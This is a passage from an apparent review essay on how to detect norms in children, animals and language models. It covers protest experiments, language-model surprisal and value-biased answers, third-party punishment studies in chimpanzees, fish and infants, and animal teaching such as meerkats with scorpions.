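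Children protested in an average of 2.47 of the four tasks after the confident action and 1.13 after the improvised one. Whether the adult had addressed the child made no difference (p = .93). This counts against Gergely and Csibra's theory of natural pedagogy, which holds that cues such as eye contact prompt children to treat what they see as general knowledge.

Children also copied the confident adult more faithfully, so they might only have been objecting that Max didn't do it their way. To check this, the researchers looked only at trials in which the child had copied the action fully. In those trials, children still protested 70% of the time after a confident action and 42% of the time after an improvised one.

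The children had seen each action the same number of times, so a count of past cases cannot explain the difference. They could still have taken the adult's confidence as a sign that people commonly use the objects this way. In that case, they would have inferred a habit and then held Max to it.

Even among the 32 children who saw an adult plainly making something up, 17 protested at least once when Max did something else. Schmidt and Rakoczy's review describes a 2016 experiment by Schmidt, Butler, Heinz and Tomasello in which three-year-olds happened to see a stranger take junk out of a trash bag and do something pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell forward with a piece of wood. When somebody else later used the junk differently, the children protested, but not if the stranger had marked the action as an accident.

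Schmidt and Rakoczy call this tendency "promiscuous normativity", by analogy with children's readiness to see purposes in natural objects. They suggest it helps children pick up many local practices quickly, even though it leads them to see rules that don't exist.

Children also turn group habits into rules. Roberts, Gelman and Ho told children about invented groups such as the Hibbles. According to Schmidt and Rakoczy, children who learn that most Hibbles wear red clothing infer that a new Hibble should wear red. The children aren't told that red is compulsory, and an adult might think the Hibbles just like the colour.

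These results make the criterion awkward to apply. Three-year-olds would often fail a test that required them to separate rules cleanly from habits, yet the protest experiments give better evidence of norm cognition in them than in any infant or animal. A subject that objects to harmless oddities may understand rules but see too many of them. It may also just dislike surprises, and a researcher cannot tell which from the objections alone.

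The accident condition in the junk experiment helps distinguish a rule from a habit. Whether the stranger acted deliberately or by accident, the second person departed from the only use of the junk that the children had seen. If the children merely disliked the unfamiliar, they should have objected in both cases.

### Common or rare, permitted or forbidden

An action can be common or rare whether or not it is permitted, which gives four kinds of case. Suppose a library's reading room forbids all talking and singing. Readers usually sit at the desks, but nobody minds if they stand. Whispering is common, although it still gets angry looks. Singing is forbidden too, and hardly anyone does it.

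The table shows what three kinds of observer would do. "Surprise" means a measure such as looking time or pupil size, and "objection" means protest or some other attempt to correct the reader.

| What a reader does | Observer who tracks only what is usual | Observer who keeps rules and habits apart | Observer who turns habits into rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sits at a desk (common, permitted) | No reaction | No reaction | No reaction |
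| Stands while reading (rare, permitted) | Surprise | Surprise, but no objection | Surprise and objection |
| Whispers (common, forbidden) | No reaction | Objection, but little surprise | No reaction, unless someone has stated the rule |
| Sings (rare, forbidden) | Surprise | Surprise and objection | Surprise and objection |

Sitting and singing are poor test cases, because a measure of surprise gives the same result for all three observers. Yet the infanticide study relied on this kind of comparison, between rare behavior that might be forbidden and common behavior that is not. The sharing studies probably did too, if the infants had mostly seen people share evenly.

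Standing and whispering are more informative if researchers measure both surprise and objection. Measuring surprise alone would not distinguish the first two observers in any row. If researchers recorded only objections, they might mistake the third observer's complaint about standing for ordinary irritation at something odd.

The traffic-light story that Brandl and colleagues acted out for children included both kinds of mixed case, although they designed it for another purpose. Crossing on red is forbidden but fairly common, while crossing the yard after announcing a plan to cross the road is permitted but unexpected. Far more children objected to the second. Nearly all the children knew the traffic rule, but judging by their objections alone, they resemble the third observer, or someone who is just bothered by surprises.

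Cases like whispering are hard to create in a laboratory. The experimenter has to show many violations without suggesting that the rule has lapsed, and the most natural way to do that is to have bystanders object. But then the subject can learn to predict the objections, as the infants in Köster and Hepach's experiment may have done. A further trial in which nobody else reacts would show whether the subject objects on its own.

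### Surprise in a language model

A language model's surprise is easier to measure than an infant's. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every token, a word or part of a word, that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur gives the probability of the whole passage:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The usual measure of surprise is surprisal, −log₂ P, where P is the probability the model gives a continuation. A continuation with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of one in 1,024 has 10 bits. Researchers can compute surprisal without having the model write anything, so politeness or a reluctance to criticize can't hide the result, as it might in a test of protest.

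The probability a language model gives a sentence is not the probability of the event the sentence describes. People rarely write that a reader sat down at a desk, but they might well write about one who burst into song. Longer sentences also get lower probabilities, whatever they are about. Comparing short, matched continuations of the same passage is therefore better than comparing unrelated sentences.

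Some researchers define norms in a way that excludes the mixed cases. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) characterizes "normativity" at a given point in a text by a summary statistic of the continuations to which the model gives high probability, such as their mean or the single most likely path. This may be a useful measure of what is typical for a model, but it measures a statistical regularity, and by that standard whispering in the library would be more normative than standing.

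*Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022) distinguishes conforming to a norm from following it, which this definition does not. A model that predicts language well conforms to regularities in how people speak. Someone who participates in a norm also thinks people ought to speak this way, and may criticize a person who doesn't, or the norm itself.

Programmers can build the distinction between rules and habits into a system by hand. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) describes a system with one set of rules for statements such as "People commonly do X" and another for statements of obligation. The wording can still mislead, because "must" can mean either that something is required or that it is causally necessary. Nobody writes such rules into a language model, so experiments are needed to find out whether it distinguishes what people commonly do from what they are obliged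 to do.

### Do models mix the average with the ideal?

Bear and colleagues (2020) asked some people for the average amount of various things, others for the ideal amount, and others for the first number that came to mind. For sugary drinks per week, people put the average at 9.17 and the ideal at 2.41, while the first number that came to mind was 5.91. For 29 of the 40 topics, the number that came to mind differed from the average in the direction of the ideal. So even adults who can distinguish what is usual from what is desirable mix the two when they answer quickly.

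Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, put similar questions to GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. In their clearest experiment, they invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave the model the weekly hours of 100 people, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45. In one version, doctors recommended glubbing and people with more hours got better grades. In another, fewer hours were better. They then asked the model for the first number of hours that came to mind, and repeated each version 100 times.

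The model's answers averaged 46.7 when more was better and 36.5 when less was better. The researchers found no significant shift when there were no grades or when grades were assigned at random. The model could report the average accurately when they asked for it, so a simple failure to work out what was usual probably doesn't explain the result.

Their experiment on real topics is much weaker. GPT-4's first answer fell on the ideal side of its own average for 24 of 36 topics (p = 0.033), which is consistent with the same effect, but most of the answers were close to 3 whatever the question. For the number of calories a person consumes in a day, the model gave an average of 2,400, an ideal of 2,000, and a first answer of 3.7. Many of the topics were undesirable, such as lies or parking tickets, and the model gave an ideal of zero for them. A habit of answering "3" would therefore often land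 on the ideal side without any pull towards the ideal.

Sivaprasad and colleagues later extended the work to 500 concepts and 15 models. They report in *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025) that the pull towards the ideal appears across models and subjects and grows with model size and post-training. They say they have only coarsely separated the possible sources of the ideals, such as pretraining and post-training.

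An ideal also differs from a norm. Someone who glubs for only 20 hours a week may be missing out on health benefits, but they haven't broken a rule, and nobody has grounds to complain. The experiment therefore shows that a model's answers can reflect what is good as well as what is common, but not how a model treats what is forbidden.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, studied the effect of post-training more directly. They compared 120 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model, which has had only pretraining, and a post-trained version of it. The task was to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in games of several rounds, such as bargaining over money or deciding whether to trust a seller. The researchers took the probabilities that a model gave to the possible decisions and rescaled them to add up to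 one. For a choice between accepting and rejecting an offer, the predicted chance of acceptance was

P(accept) / (P(accept) + P(reject)).

In 213 of the 235 valid comparisons, the base model's predictions correlated better with what people did than the post-trained model's predictions. The advantage remained when both models in a pair received the same plain text, so question format does not explain it. But the post-trained models did better on one-round games, by about four to one, and on choices between lotteries, by about two to one. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts predictions towards behaviour that people endorse, and away from the retaliation and bluffing that develop over repeated play.

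"Normative" has a different meaning in their paper, where it covers both what people approve of and game-theoretic solutions, which can conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The game-theoretic solution is to betray when they play only once, while many people would call that wrong. In one-round games, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to the game-theoretic solution, which is evidence of a shift towards textbook answers rather than towards social rules. Post-training also makes a model's outputs less varied, which alone could make it worse at predicting people who behave in many different ways.

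Both lines of work mean that, in a two-by-two test, a model's probabilities are not a clean measure of how common an action is. A model may give whispering a low probability partly because whispering is improper, and a researcher who took the low probability as a sign of rarity would wrongly classify a common action as rare. This is a particular risk with post-trained models. A base model is probably better for estimating what is usual, although it too learned from what people chose to write down.

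Fixing the frequencies in the experiment is safer, as Sivaprasad and colleagues did with glubbing. They varied what was graded as good while keeping the distribution of hours the same. A full test would also vary how many people do each thing, and replace the grades with information about what others tolerate or object to. The researcher could then measure the probability the model assigns to each action separately from whether it objects to that action. The actions would have to be invented to avoid the text confound, because people have written judgments as well as descriptions of familiar actions such as whispering in libraries.

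## Third-party punishment in children, infants and animals

When a chimpanzee attacks another that has just taken its food, it may be retaliating for the loss or enforcing a rule. Retaliation doesn't explain an attack by a bystander who has lost nothing, so third-party punishment is treated as strong evidence of a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces much of its prominence to economic games from the early 2000s, in which adults paid to punish antisocial players even when they had only been watching.

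Third-party punishment could also help to explain how large groups cooperate. Suppose a cheat gains 10 points and each person who punishes the cheat takes away 3. If only the victim punishes, the cheat still ends up 7 points ahead. If three bystanders join in, the cheat ends up 2 points behind. But each bystander makes a sacrifice for a benefit that everybody shares, which suggests that punishers get something else out of it.

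A bystander who punishes a wrongdoer without gaining anything may still not be enforcing a norm. Fitzpatrick (2020), in *Chimpanzee normativity*, imagines a high-ranking chimpanzee who can't bear to see infants harmed and attacks anyone who harms them. This chimpanzee would be forcing its own preference on the others, without judging that they had broken a rule. Third-party punishment therefore rules out revenge as a motive, but not sympathy for the victim or dislike of what the wrongdoer did.

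### Part of a norm, or evidence for one

The Encyclopedia distinguishes two claims about how third-party punishment relates to norms. It attributes to Riedl and colleagues (2012) the claim that third-party punishment is constitutive of social norms, so a group without it has no social norms. Schlingloff and Moore (2017) make the weaker claim that it is the only adequate behavioural evidence for norms. On their view, a group could have norms even if its members never punished on anyone else's behalf, but an observer would have no good grounds for concluding that it had them.

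Whether third-party punishment is a necessary part of having norms or only evidence of them matters most when researchers look for it and don't find it. Its absence shows that a group has no norms if having norms requires such punishment, but otherwise the group may still have them.

*In search of animal normativity* (Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) points out that theories of how norms work in the mind also differ greatly in how much weight they give punishment. On some theories, humans have a specialised mental system for norms that includes a motive to punish violators for its own sake, so an animal that never punishes as a bystander probably lacks such a system. Jordan Theriault and colleagues instead treat third-party punishment as a separate mechanism that works alongside the pressure of other people's expectations, and Jonathan Birch treats it as one of many kinds of behaviour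 that norms regulate. On these theories, third-party punishment in an animal would be evidence that it has norms, but its absence would be only weak evidence that it doesn't.

Researchers don't agree on what counts as punishment either. According to *Human and nonhuman norms* (Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra, 2024), the classic biological definition requires the punisher to accept a loss in order to deprive the target of a benefit. Writers on human norms often include much milder responses, such as gossip, a disapproving posture or a refusal to cooperate. *Enactment of Third-Party Punishment by 4-Year-Olds* adds a condition about motive, defining third-party punishment as harm that somebody inflicts because the target violated a social norm.

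In a test for norms, it is safer to define third-party punishment by what the bystander does and to investigate the motive experimentally. If the definition included the motive, an observer would have to know that the punisher was responding to a broken norm before counting the act as punishment, so the act could hardly serve as evidence of the norm.

### Children who pay to punish

In *Costly third-party punishment in young children*, McAuliffe, Jordan and Warneken (2015) asked five- and six-year-olds to accept or reject proposed divisions of resources between two other children, who were absent and anonymous. A division took effect only if the participant accepted it. Rejecting was free in some cases, and in others the participant had to give up some of their own resources to do so.

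The six-year-olds rejected unfair proposals more often than fair ones, but the five-year-olds did not. The fair proposals serve as a comparison because some children might simply enjoy rejecting things. Revenge is also an unlikely motive, since neither of the other children had done anything to the participant.

Children punished less when they had to give something up to do it, which shows that they valued what they were giving up. If they had punished just as much either way, they might not have cared about the loss, and their willingness to accept it would have meant little. Any test in which AI agents spend points to punish also needs to check whether they punish less when doing so uses up points.

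Costly punishment may start earlier than six. *Young Children Police Group Members at Personal Cost* (Yudkin, Van Bavel and Rhodes, 2018) reports a more naturalistic experiment with children aged three to six, in which even the three- and four-year-olds engaged in costly punishment. The five-year-olds in the earlier study may have had trouble with a task about strangers they never saw, so their failure to punish isn't good evidence that they were unwilling to.

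In *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing*, McAuliffe, Bangayan and colleagues (2025) tested 535 children aged 5 to 15 in six countries. They concluded that children in all six punished unfair sharing, though not in the same way. In Canada, India, Peru and the United States, older children were more likely than younger ones to punish selfish sharing. Children in Canada and the United States punished more when they gave up nothing to do so, whereas children in Uganda punished selfishness more when punishing required a sacrifice.

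Research on adults, reviewed in *Motivations for children's third party punishment* (Arini, Wiggs and Kenward, 2021), suggests several ways these children might gain from punishing. Adults who punish unfairness seem to be moved more by envy of the wrongdoer's larger share than by anger on the victim's behalf. They spend more on punishment when they know an audience will hear of their decision. They may also punish to avoid other bystanders' disapproval, or to show that they can be trusted.

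Children could have similar motives. Even when the recipients are anonymous, a child may want to impress the experimenter. This might also help to explain the result from Uganda, since a gesture is more impressive when it involves a sacrifice, but this is a guess. *Children's Third-Party Punishment Reveals a Genuine Concern for Fairness and Justice* (2026) defends the opposite view of the children's motives.

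Even if children punish to improve their reputation, their behaviour would still be relevant to norms, because punishing a selfish person only improves someone's reputation if the audience disapproves of selfishness. A child who punishes to impress others may give better evidence about the audience's norms than about what the child thinks people ought to do. Envy is a more serious alternative explanation, because an envious child could resent someone else's large share without anyone thinking it wrong.

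Young children may prefer helping the victim to punishing the wrongdoer. *Restorative Justice in Children* (Riedl, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) found that three-year-olds stepped in for a victim as much as for themselves, and preferred to return displaced objects to their owner. These children could have looked indifferent in a test that only let them hurt the wrongdoer.

### Chimpanzees and stolen food

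The same four researchers had earlier carried out the best-known test of third-party punishment in animals. National Geographic's *Unlike humans, chimpanzees only punish when they’ve been personally wronged* (2012) describes the design. Thirteen chimpanzees took turns as victim, thief and bystander, in three cages around a central space. The victim moved five sliders on a transparent puzzle box to bring food to the bottom. The experimenter then opened a flap so that the victim could reach the food, and a second flap that gave the thief a rope to pull the food away. The bystander could pull another rope to open a trapdoor in front of the thief's cage, which dropped the stolen food out of reach.

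The bystander could never get the food, so hunger would not explain why a chimpanzee pulled the rope. In a control condition, the experimenter visibly took the food away from the victim. A bystander that merely liked pulling ropes, or got upset whenever food moved, should have pulled as often in this condition as after a theft.

The bystanders rarely opened the trapdoor, and they were no more likely to open it after a theft than in the control condition. This was true even when the bystander outranked the thief or was a close relative of the victim. When the stolen food was their own, however, dominant chimpanzees regularly opened the trapdoor on subordinate thieves. Riedl and colleagues concluded that chimpanzee punishment is of the "might makes right" variety.

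Their retaliation makes the negative result much more informative, because it shows that at least the dominant chimpanzees understood the trapdoor, minded theft and were willing to act against a thief. Most studies that found no protest in animals lack such a comparison.

The primatologist Frans de Waal still advised caution. Chimpanzees rarely have the chance to deprive another of food without getting it themselves, so the situation may have meant little to them. Earlier experiments had also suggested that chimpanzees don't imitate or spontaneously help one another, but better studies later found that they do both. De Waal wanted to see what people would do in the same situation if nobody told them what the experiment was about.

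Fitzpatrick adds that the bystander had to act at once, in a single encounter outside normal social life. A chimpanzee might instead avoid the thief for days, or refuse to cooperate with it. Chimpanzees may also not treat food theft as a serious offence, although Riedl's team thought that if they treated anything as one, it would be food theft, because they prize food so much. The later work with children raises a further problem, because a bystander who wanted the victim to have its food back could not return it, and could only make sure that nobody ate it.

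Bystanders do sometimes intervene when chimpanzees have more freedom. Scientific American's *Like Humans, Chimps Reward Cooperation and Punish Freeloaders* describes an experiment in which a small group could choose whether, and with whom, to work for food. Over 94 hour-long sessions, the researchers counted 3,565 cooperative acts and 14 interventions by third parties, usually high-ranking ones, or about one intervention every seven hours. The chimpanzees more often dealt with competitive animals by working with tolerant ones instead. This could be a form of sanction, but it could also be explained by self-interest, since a competitive partner might take their food.

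### Breaking up fights

High-ranking chimpanzees also break up fights between others, a behavior researchers call policing. Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues (2012), in *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees*, observed it in four captive groups. In one group, only the two top-ranking males policed. In the other three, high-ranking animals of both sexes did, and they intervened in fights between males, between females and between the sexes. Policing was rare in all four groups, but more common when a group was unstable. The researchers suggest that it mainly serves to keep the group stable, and that it may reflect "community concern".

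A high-ranking animal benefits more than others from a stable group, and risks less by intervening in fights. *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* reviews several other selfish explanations. For example, a male may gain sexually by preventing violence between females, and can protect his rank by choosing whom to support. Keith Jensen, one of Riedl's co-authors, suggested to National Geographic that the animals may simply find fighting annoying. The finding about unstable groups doesn't distinguish between these explanations, since instability threatens a dominant animal's position as well as the community.

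Policing also differs from punishment in that a truly impartial intervener does not single out whichever animal started the fight. The intervener may be enforcing a rule against fighting, but its behaviour gives no sign that it sees one animal as the wrongdoer and the other as the victim.

Sceptics think this behaviour can be explained without norms. *The emergence of human prosociality* accepts that primates follow some rules that others enforce, such as the rule that subordinates don't take food from dominants, but argues that individual learning and fear of retaliation are enough to explain this, without the rules being binding or general. It also notes that a chimpanzee who loses food may scream loudly enough to bring others, who sometimes chase or threaten the thief. Such incidents would be a natural place to look for third-party punishment outside the laboratory, if observers could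 establish that the chimpanzees who joined in had nothing to gain.

### Paying to watch a punishment

The food-theft experiment measured whether chimpanzees would punish, but not whether they wanted to see punishment happen. Mendes, Steinbeis and colleagues (2018) tested this with chimpanzees and with children aged four to six in *Preschool children and chimpanzees incur costs to watch punishment of antisocial others*. Each subject first learned from direct interaction that one agent was friendly and another antisocial. The agents were people for the chimpanzees and puppets for the children. The subject then saw somebody punish each agent. To keep watching, chimpanzees had to exert physical effort, and children had to give up a currency they valued.

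The chimpanzees and the six-year-olds preferred to watch the antisocial agent being punished. Children under six were willing to pay to watch whether or not the agent was antisocial, so their payments did not show that they distinguished deserved from undeserved punishment. MPI CBS's *Vengeance is sweet and expensive* reports that the chimpanzees declined to keep watching and protested strongly when the victim was the friendly keeper.

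A grudge explains the chimpanzees' effort to watch the punishment better than material self-interest does, because they gained nothing material from it. The antisocial agent had behaved badly towards the subject, so Andrews and colleagues class the result as second-party punishment. The subjects also didn't punish anyone themselves. Their effort to watch someone else do it may show that they enjoyed the punishment, but not that they would have imposed it. Steinbeis cautioned that the team could not say for certain that the subjects felt spite.

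A version of the experiment in which the subject only watches the agent mistreat a stranger would rule out a personal grudge as the motive. If chimpanzees still went to some trouble to see the agent suffer, that would be hard to reconcile with the view that they care only about wrongs to themselves.

### Cleaner fish and their clients

According to Andrews and colleagues, the clearest case of third-party punishment in any animal is in the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish. Cleaners eat parasites off larger fish, known as clients. They prefer the client's mucus, but eating it harms the client. A male and a female may serve a client together. Nichola Raihani and colleagues (2010) found that when the female cheats by eating mucus, the male chases her aggressively.

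The male is a third party under the definition because the female has bitten the client, not him, but he still has an interest of his own. National Geographic points out that he may only be stopping his partner from annoying their clients. A male also controls a territory in which several females offer the same service, so how clients are treated there affects him.

A restaurant owner who shouts at a waiter for stealing from a customer has a self-interested reason to do so, because the theft will drive the customer away. To show that the male fish was doing more than protecting his own interests, an experimenter would have to find males that chase a cheating female even when they lose nothing if the client leaves.

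Cleaner fish do respond to how others might react. Andrews and colleagues cite findings that cleaners cooperate more when other potential clients are watching, and cheat more when their partner cannot see them. Both findings are consistent with the fish having learned that bad behaviour has bad consequences for them. This may be enough for a norm to exist under the definition of a normative regularity, because other fish's responses maintain the pattern. It is much weaker evidence that any of the fish has an ought-thought.

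So the best-documented animal case is also one of the easiest to explain by self-interest. Animals are likely to punish most reliably when they benefit from it, so the cases that are easiest to find will often be poor evidence of norms.

### Infants who choose between helpers and hinderers

Punishing on someone else's behalf requires telling the wrongdoer from the victim. An experiment by Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in which one puppet helped a climber up a hill and another pushed it down, seemed to show that infants also prefer those who treat others well. But a replication in 37 laboratories by the ManyBabies consortium found no significant preference for the helper.

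A negative result on this scale deserves more weight than the original finding, which came from a single team and small groups of infants. The hill experiment is therefore no longer a secure basis for claims about infant morality, though infants may still care how others behave in some settings.

Even if infants reliably preferred helpers, the preference could have more than one explanation. In *Bonobos prefer individuals that hinder others*, Krupenye and Hare (2018) showed 24 bonobos animations of helping and hindering, and the bonobos preferred the hinderer. One explanation is that an individual who gets away with obstructing others is probably dominant and would make a powerful ally. The bonobos evidently noticed how one character treated another, but on this explanation they used the information to choose a useful partner. Infants who reach for a helper may also be choosing a useful partner,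 but expect the helper to be the more useful one.

### Punishing with a glance

In *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants*, Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues (2022) gave eight-month-olds a way to punish a character, rather than just choose a nice one. An eye tracker followed the infant's gaze on a screen, and when the infant looked at a figure for half a second, a stone fell and crushed the figure.

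In the first experiment, 24 infants practised with plain coloured balls. They then had ten trials in which they could look at either of two geometric figures with eyes. Next they watched, three times, a 20-second film in which one figure repeatedly hit the other. Ten more trials followed. If the infants wanted to punish the aggressor, they should have looked at it more often after the film than before.

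They did, and the odds of choosing the aggressor roughly doubled (odds ratio 2.1). To measure the strength of the evidence, Kanakogi and colleagues used a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF = P(data | the film changed the choices) / P(data | it did not).

The first experiment gave a Bayes factor of 2.5, which the researchers called only anecdotal evidence (a value of 1 favours neither hypothesis). They therefore repeated the experiment with 24 new infants and obtained an odds ratio of 2.4 and a Bayes factor of 24, which counts as strong evidence.

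Three control experiments, each with another 24 infants, tested simpler explanations:

- Interest in the aggressor: the stone fell softly and did little harm. Infants who just found the aggressor interesting should still have looked at it more, but they didn't (BF 0.27).
- Expecting to see the aggressor crushed: the link between looking at a figure and the stone falling on it held only half the time. Infants who were waiting for a punishment, without trying to cause one, should still have watched the aggressor. Again, they did not look at it more (BF 0.25).
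- Dislike of collisions: the figures had no eyes and didn't seem to move by themselves, so the film showed objects bumping into each other. The infants' choices did not clearly change (BF 0.60), but this is very weak evidence that there was no effect.

Kanakogi and colleagues also compared the experiments directly, because an effect in one experiment and none in another does not prove that the two differ. The replication showed a clearly larger effect than the experiments with the soft stone and the unreliable stone. The first experiment differed clearly only from the one with the unreliable stone. Neither differed clearly from the experiment with lifeless objects. The evidence that the infants were responding to an attack, rather than to an unpleasant collision, is therefore the weakest part of the study. The researchers suggest that some infants may have seen the objects as alive despite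 the changes.

The infants had no obvious self-interest in the outcome. The figures had done nothing to them, and the infants had no reputation to protect and nothing to win. But looking required no sacrifice, so this was not costly punishment. Kanakogi and colleagues acknowledge that the infants may have wanted equal treatment rather than punishment, since one figure had already been attacked and the other had not, and that they cannot tell whether the infants were aware of punishing anyone.

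The offence was hitting, which an infant may dislike without any idea of a rule against it. Nearly all experiments on third-party punishment have the same problem, because the offender steals, shares unfairly or attacks. They rule out that the punisher is reacting to its own losses, but it may still be reacting to harm done to somebody else rather than to a broken rule. The protest experiments with pointless games are better in this respect, because nobody gets hurt when a puppet plays a game the wrong way.

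### Do norms need bystanders who punish?

People clearly have norms, so their behaviour is a good test of the claim that norms require third-party punishment. Fitzpatrick describes an experiment by Pedersen and colleagues (2018) in which participants became angry at and punished a stranger who insulted them, but not one who insulted somebody else. Fitzpatrick compares these participants to the chimpanzees in the food-theft experiment. Economic games may make people seem more punitive than they are, because they put participants in a narrow situation with a ready-made way to punish.

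Salali (2015) reports that the willingness to punish as a third party also varies between cultures, from zero in some societies to very strong in others. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, rarely punish as third parties, though they have norms about matters such as incest and infidelity. Among the Kiowa of North America and the Mentawai of Indonesia, outsiders who got involved in a dispute mostly tried to settle it. According to Fitzpatrick, third-party punishment tends to be more important in larger groups, where people meet the same partners less often and cheats are harder to catch. In a small group, victims may only need to refuse to deal with the offender again.

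These cases count heavily against the claim that third-party punishment is part of what a norm is. A defender could reply that the Hadza would punish if they had to, or that the threat of punishment is enough. Fitzpatrick agrees that threats can work as well as punishment. But a threat that nobody carries out is hard to observe, so a definition based on it would no longer give researchers a practical test. A defender could also broaden "punishment" to include every cold look and refusal to cooperate. That would make the claim much more plausible, but chimpanzees would no longer obviously fail the test.

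The Hadza case is less of a problem for the weaker claim, which is about evidence. Anthropologists can learn about Hadza norms by asking the Hadza, so they don't need to see anyone punished, but nobody can ask a chimpanzee about norms. Schlingloff and Moore could therefore accept everything known about the Hadza and still hold that only third-party punishment would be convincing evidence of norms in an animal without language.

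Answering them would require another behaviour that distinguishes a broken norm from a thwarted preference. Fitzpatrick, and Andrews and colleagues, argue that captive tests miss slower or subtler sanctions, such as shunning an offender or choosing other partners, and that rewards and inclusion may uphold norms too. The tests have been narrow, but shunning a thief also protects one's own food, so an observer who records it still has to rule out self-interest. These alternatives give researchers more behaviours to look for, but do not yet provide better evidence than third-party punishment would.

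Fitzpatrick also suggests that chimpanzees may rarely punish because they rarely break their norms. This could be true in the wild, but it does not explain the food-theft experiment, in which bystanders did nothing after the thief took the food. If that theft broke no chimpanzee norm, researchers need to identify an offence that would before they see how bystanders react. Otherwise, any failure to punish could be taken as evidence that the act broke no norm.

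His point about mixed motives is stronger. Riedl's co-author Michael Tomasello and Marco Schmidt contrast selfish enforcement with enforcement for the good of the group. But human norms often suit the powerful people who enforce them, and we still count them as norms. So a selfish explanation of policing, or of a cleaner fish's chase, weakens the evidence for a norm but doesn't rule one out.

Punishment for breaking a custom would be stronger evidence of a norm if the breach harmed nobody. Female chimpanzees who join a new group sometimes crack nuts differently from their neighbours, and Fitzpatrick notes that nobody has reported them being punished for it. He concludes that chimpanzees may care less than humans about conformity for its own sake, and could still have norms about serious matters such as the treatment of infants. That is possible, but sympathy and self-interest are hardest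 to rule out in serious matters. An experiment could avoid both by teaching a group a harmless custom, letting one member depart from it, and allowing a bystander to punish, correct or ignore that member.

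## Teaching and the copying of unnecessary actions

Group members can uphold a norm by punishing those who have broken it, or in advance by teaching it to newcomers, who can also learn it by copying. Teaching is one of the four main criteria for norm cognition. Copying might also be evidence of a norm if the copied action achieves nothing, because usefulness can't be the reason for copying it. But animals and children also teach and copy for reasons unrelated to norms.

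### A definition of teaching without intentions

Early researchers took the schoolteacher as their model and defined teaching by the intention to educate. According to Hoppitt, Brown and colleagues (2008), in *Lessons from animal teaching*, this effectively restricted teaching to humans, because intentions are so hard to establish in other animals. Caro and Hauser (1992), in *Is there teaching in nonhuman animals?*, proposed a definition that an observer can check. On their definition, an animal teaches if it meets three conditions:

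- It changes its behaviour only in the presence of a naive observer, meaning one that lacks the skill or knowledge in question. A bird that cracks snails in the same way whether or not a chick is nearby is not teaching, even if the chick learns by watching.
- The change costs the teacher something, or at least brings it no immediate benefit. This is meant to exclude behaviour that serves some other purpose and happens to be instructive.
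- As a result, the observer learns something earlier or faster than it otherwise would, or something it would not have learned at all.

The teacher may encourage or punish the learner, give it experience, or set an example. Caro and Hauser argued that the teacher doesn't need to notice the learner's progress or understand what the learner knows, since natural selection could favour teaching without either ability.

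Hoppitt and colleagues accept the definition but think the second condition doesn't exclude enough. Feeding the young meets that condition and can pass on food preferences, but it probably evolved to nourish them. In such cases they want evidence that selection has shaped the behaviour to promote learning. They find it in an ant that leads nestmates to food. The leader runs ahead only after the follower taps it with its antennae, and takes about four times as long to arrive as it would alone. The leader could get the follower there faster by carrying it, but a carried ant usually travels upside down and facing backwards, and almost certainly doesn't learn the route.

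According to *Food-Offering Calls in Wild Golden Lion Tamarins*, only four nonhuman species met all three conditions by 2018: this ant, meerkats, and two birds, the pied babbler and the superb fairywren. Chimpanzees were not among them. Some researchers consider the definition too restrictive. Thornton and McAuliffe (2012) respond to this criticism in *Teaching can teach us a lot*.

### Meerkats and scorpions

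Young meerkats depend almost entirely on older group members for food, but by three months they can handle dangerous prey such as scorpions. Alex Thornton and Katherine McAuliffe studied this transition in the Kalahari Desert in 2006, and the journalist Susan Milius described their results in Science News.

Adult meerkats normally eat their prey as soon as they catch it. When the group has young pups, adults often kill or disable the prey first, for instance by removing a scorpion's sting, and carry it to a begging pup. Thornton and McAuliffe recorded more than 2,000 feedings. The youngest pups received 65% of their prey alive, and the oldest almost 90%. The adults therefore changed their behaviour in the presence of learners, and lost time and some prey by doing so.

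To test whether the pups learned from this, the researchers gave some of them live scorpions without stings and others an equivalent amount of hard-boiled egg. After three days, all the pups given scorpions could subdue a live one, while two-thirds of the egg-fed pups let it escape. Hoppitt and colleagues add that pups given live scorpions also did better than siblings given dead ones, so being used to eating scorpions was not enough to explain their success. Caro agreed that the study satisfied his definition.

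The adults adjust their lessons mostly to the pups' begging calls, which change with age, rather than to each pup's ability. When Thornton and McAuliffe played the calls of older pups to groups with young ones, the adults brought more live prey, even though these pups were too young to handle it. When they played the calls of young pups to groups with older ones, the adults killed more of the prey. In Discover Wildlife's *Can animals teach?*, Thornton says that meerkats teach "despite not being clever".

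The adults respond to some of what the pups do. They nudge prey that a pup ignores, bring back prey that gets away, and disable prey further if the pup struggles with it. But an animal that just wanted the pup to eat would do all of this too.

### Teaching a skill without a standard

A meerkat can therefore meet Caro and Hauser's definition of teaching without any idea how one ought to handle a scorpion. The pup succeeds if it gets its meal, whether or not other meerkats approve of its method.

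A teacher that corrected a learner for using the wrong method, even though it worked, would be better evidence of a norm. Suppose a pup killed its scorpion by an unusual method that worked as well as the usual one. An adult that only wanted the pup fed would leave it alone. If the adult instead made the pup start again and do it the group's way, that would suggest the adult was holding the pup to a standard beyond getting the food. None of the meerkat behaviour described above includes this kind of correction.

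Domestic hens come slightly closer, since they at least respond to a mistake. Hoppitt and colleagues report that hens call more intensely when their chicks eat unpalatable food. But the mistake is about what is good to eat, and the evidence that the chicks learn from the calls is weak.

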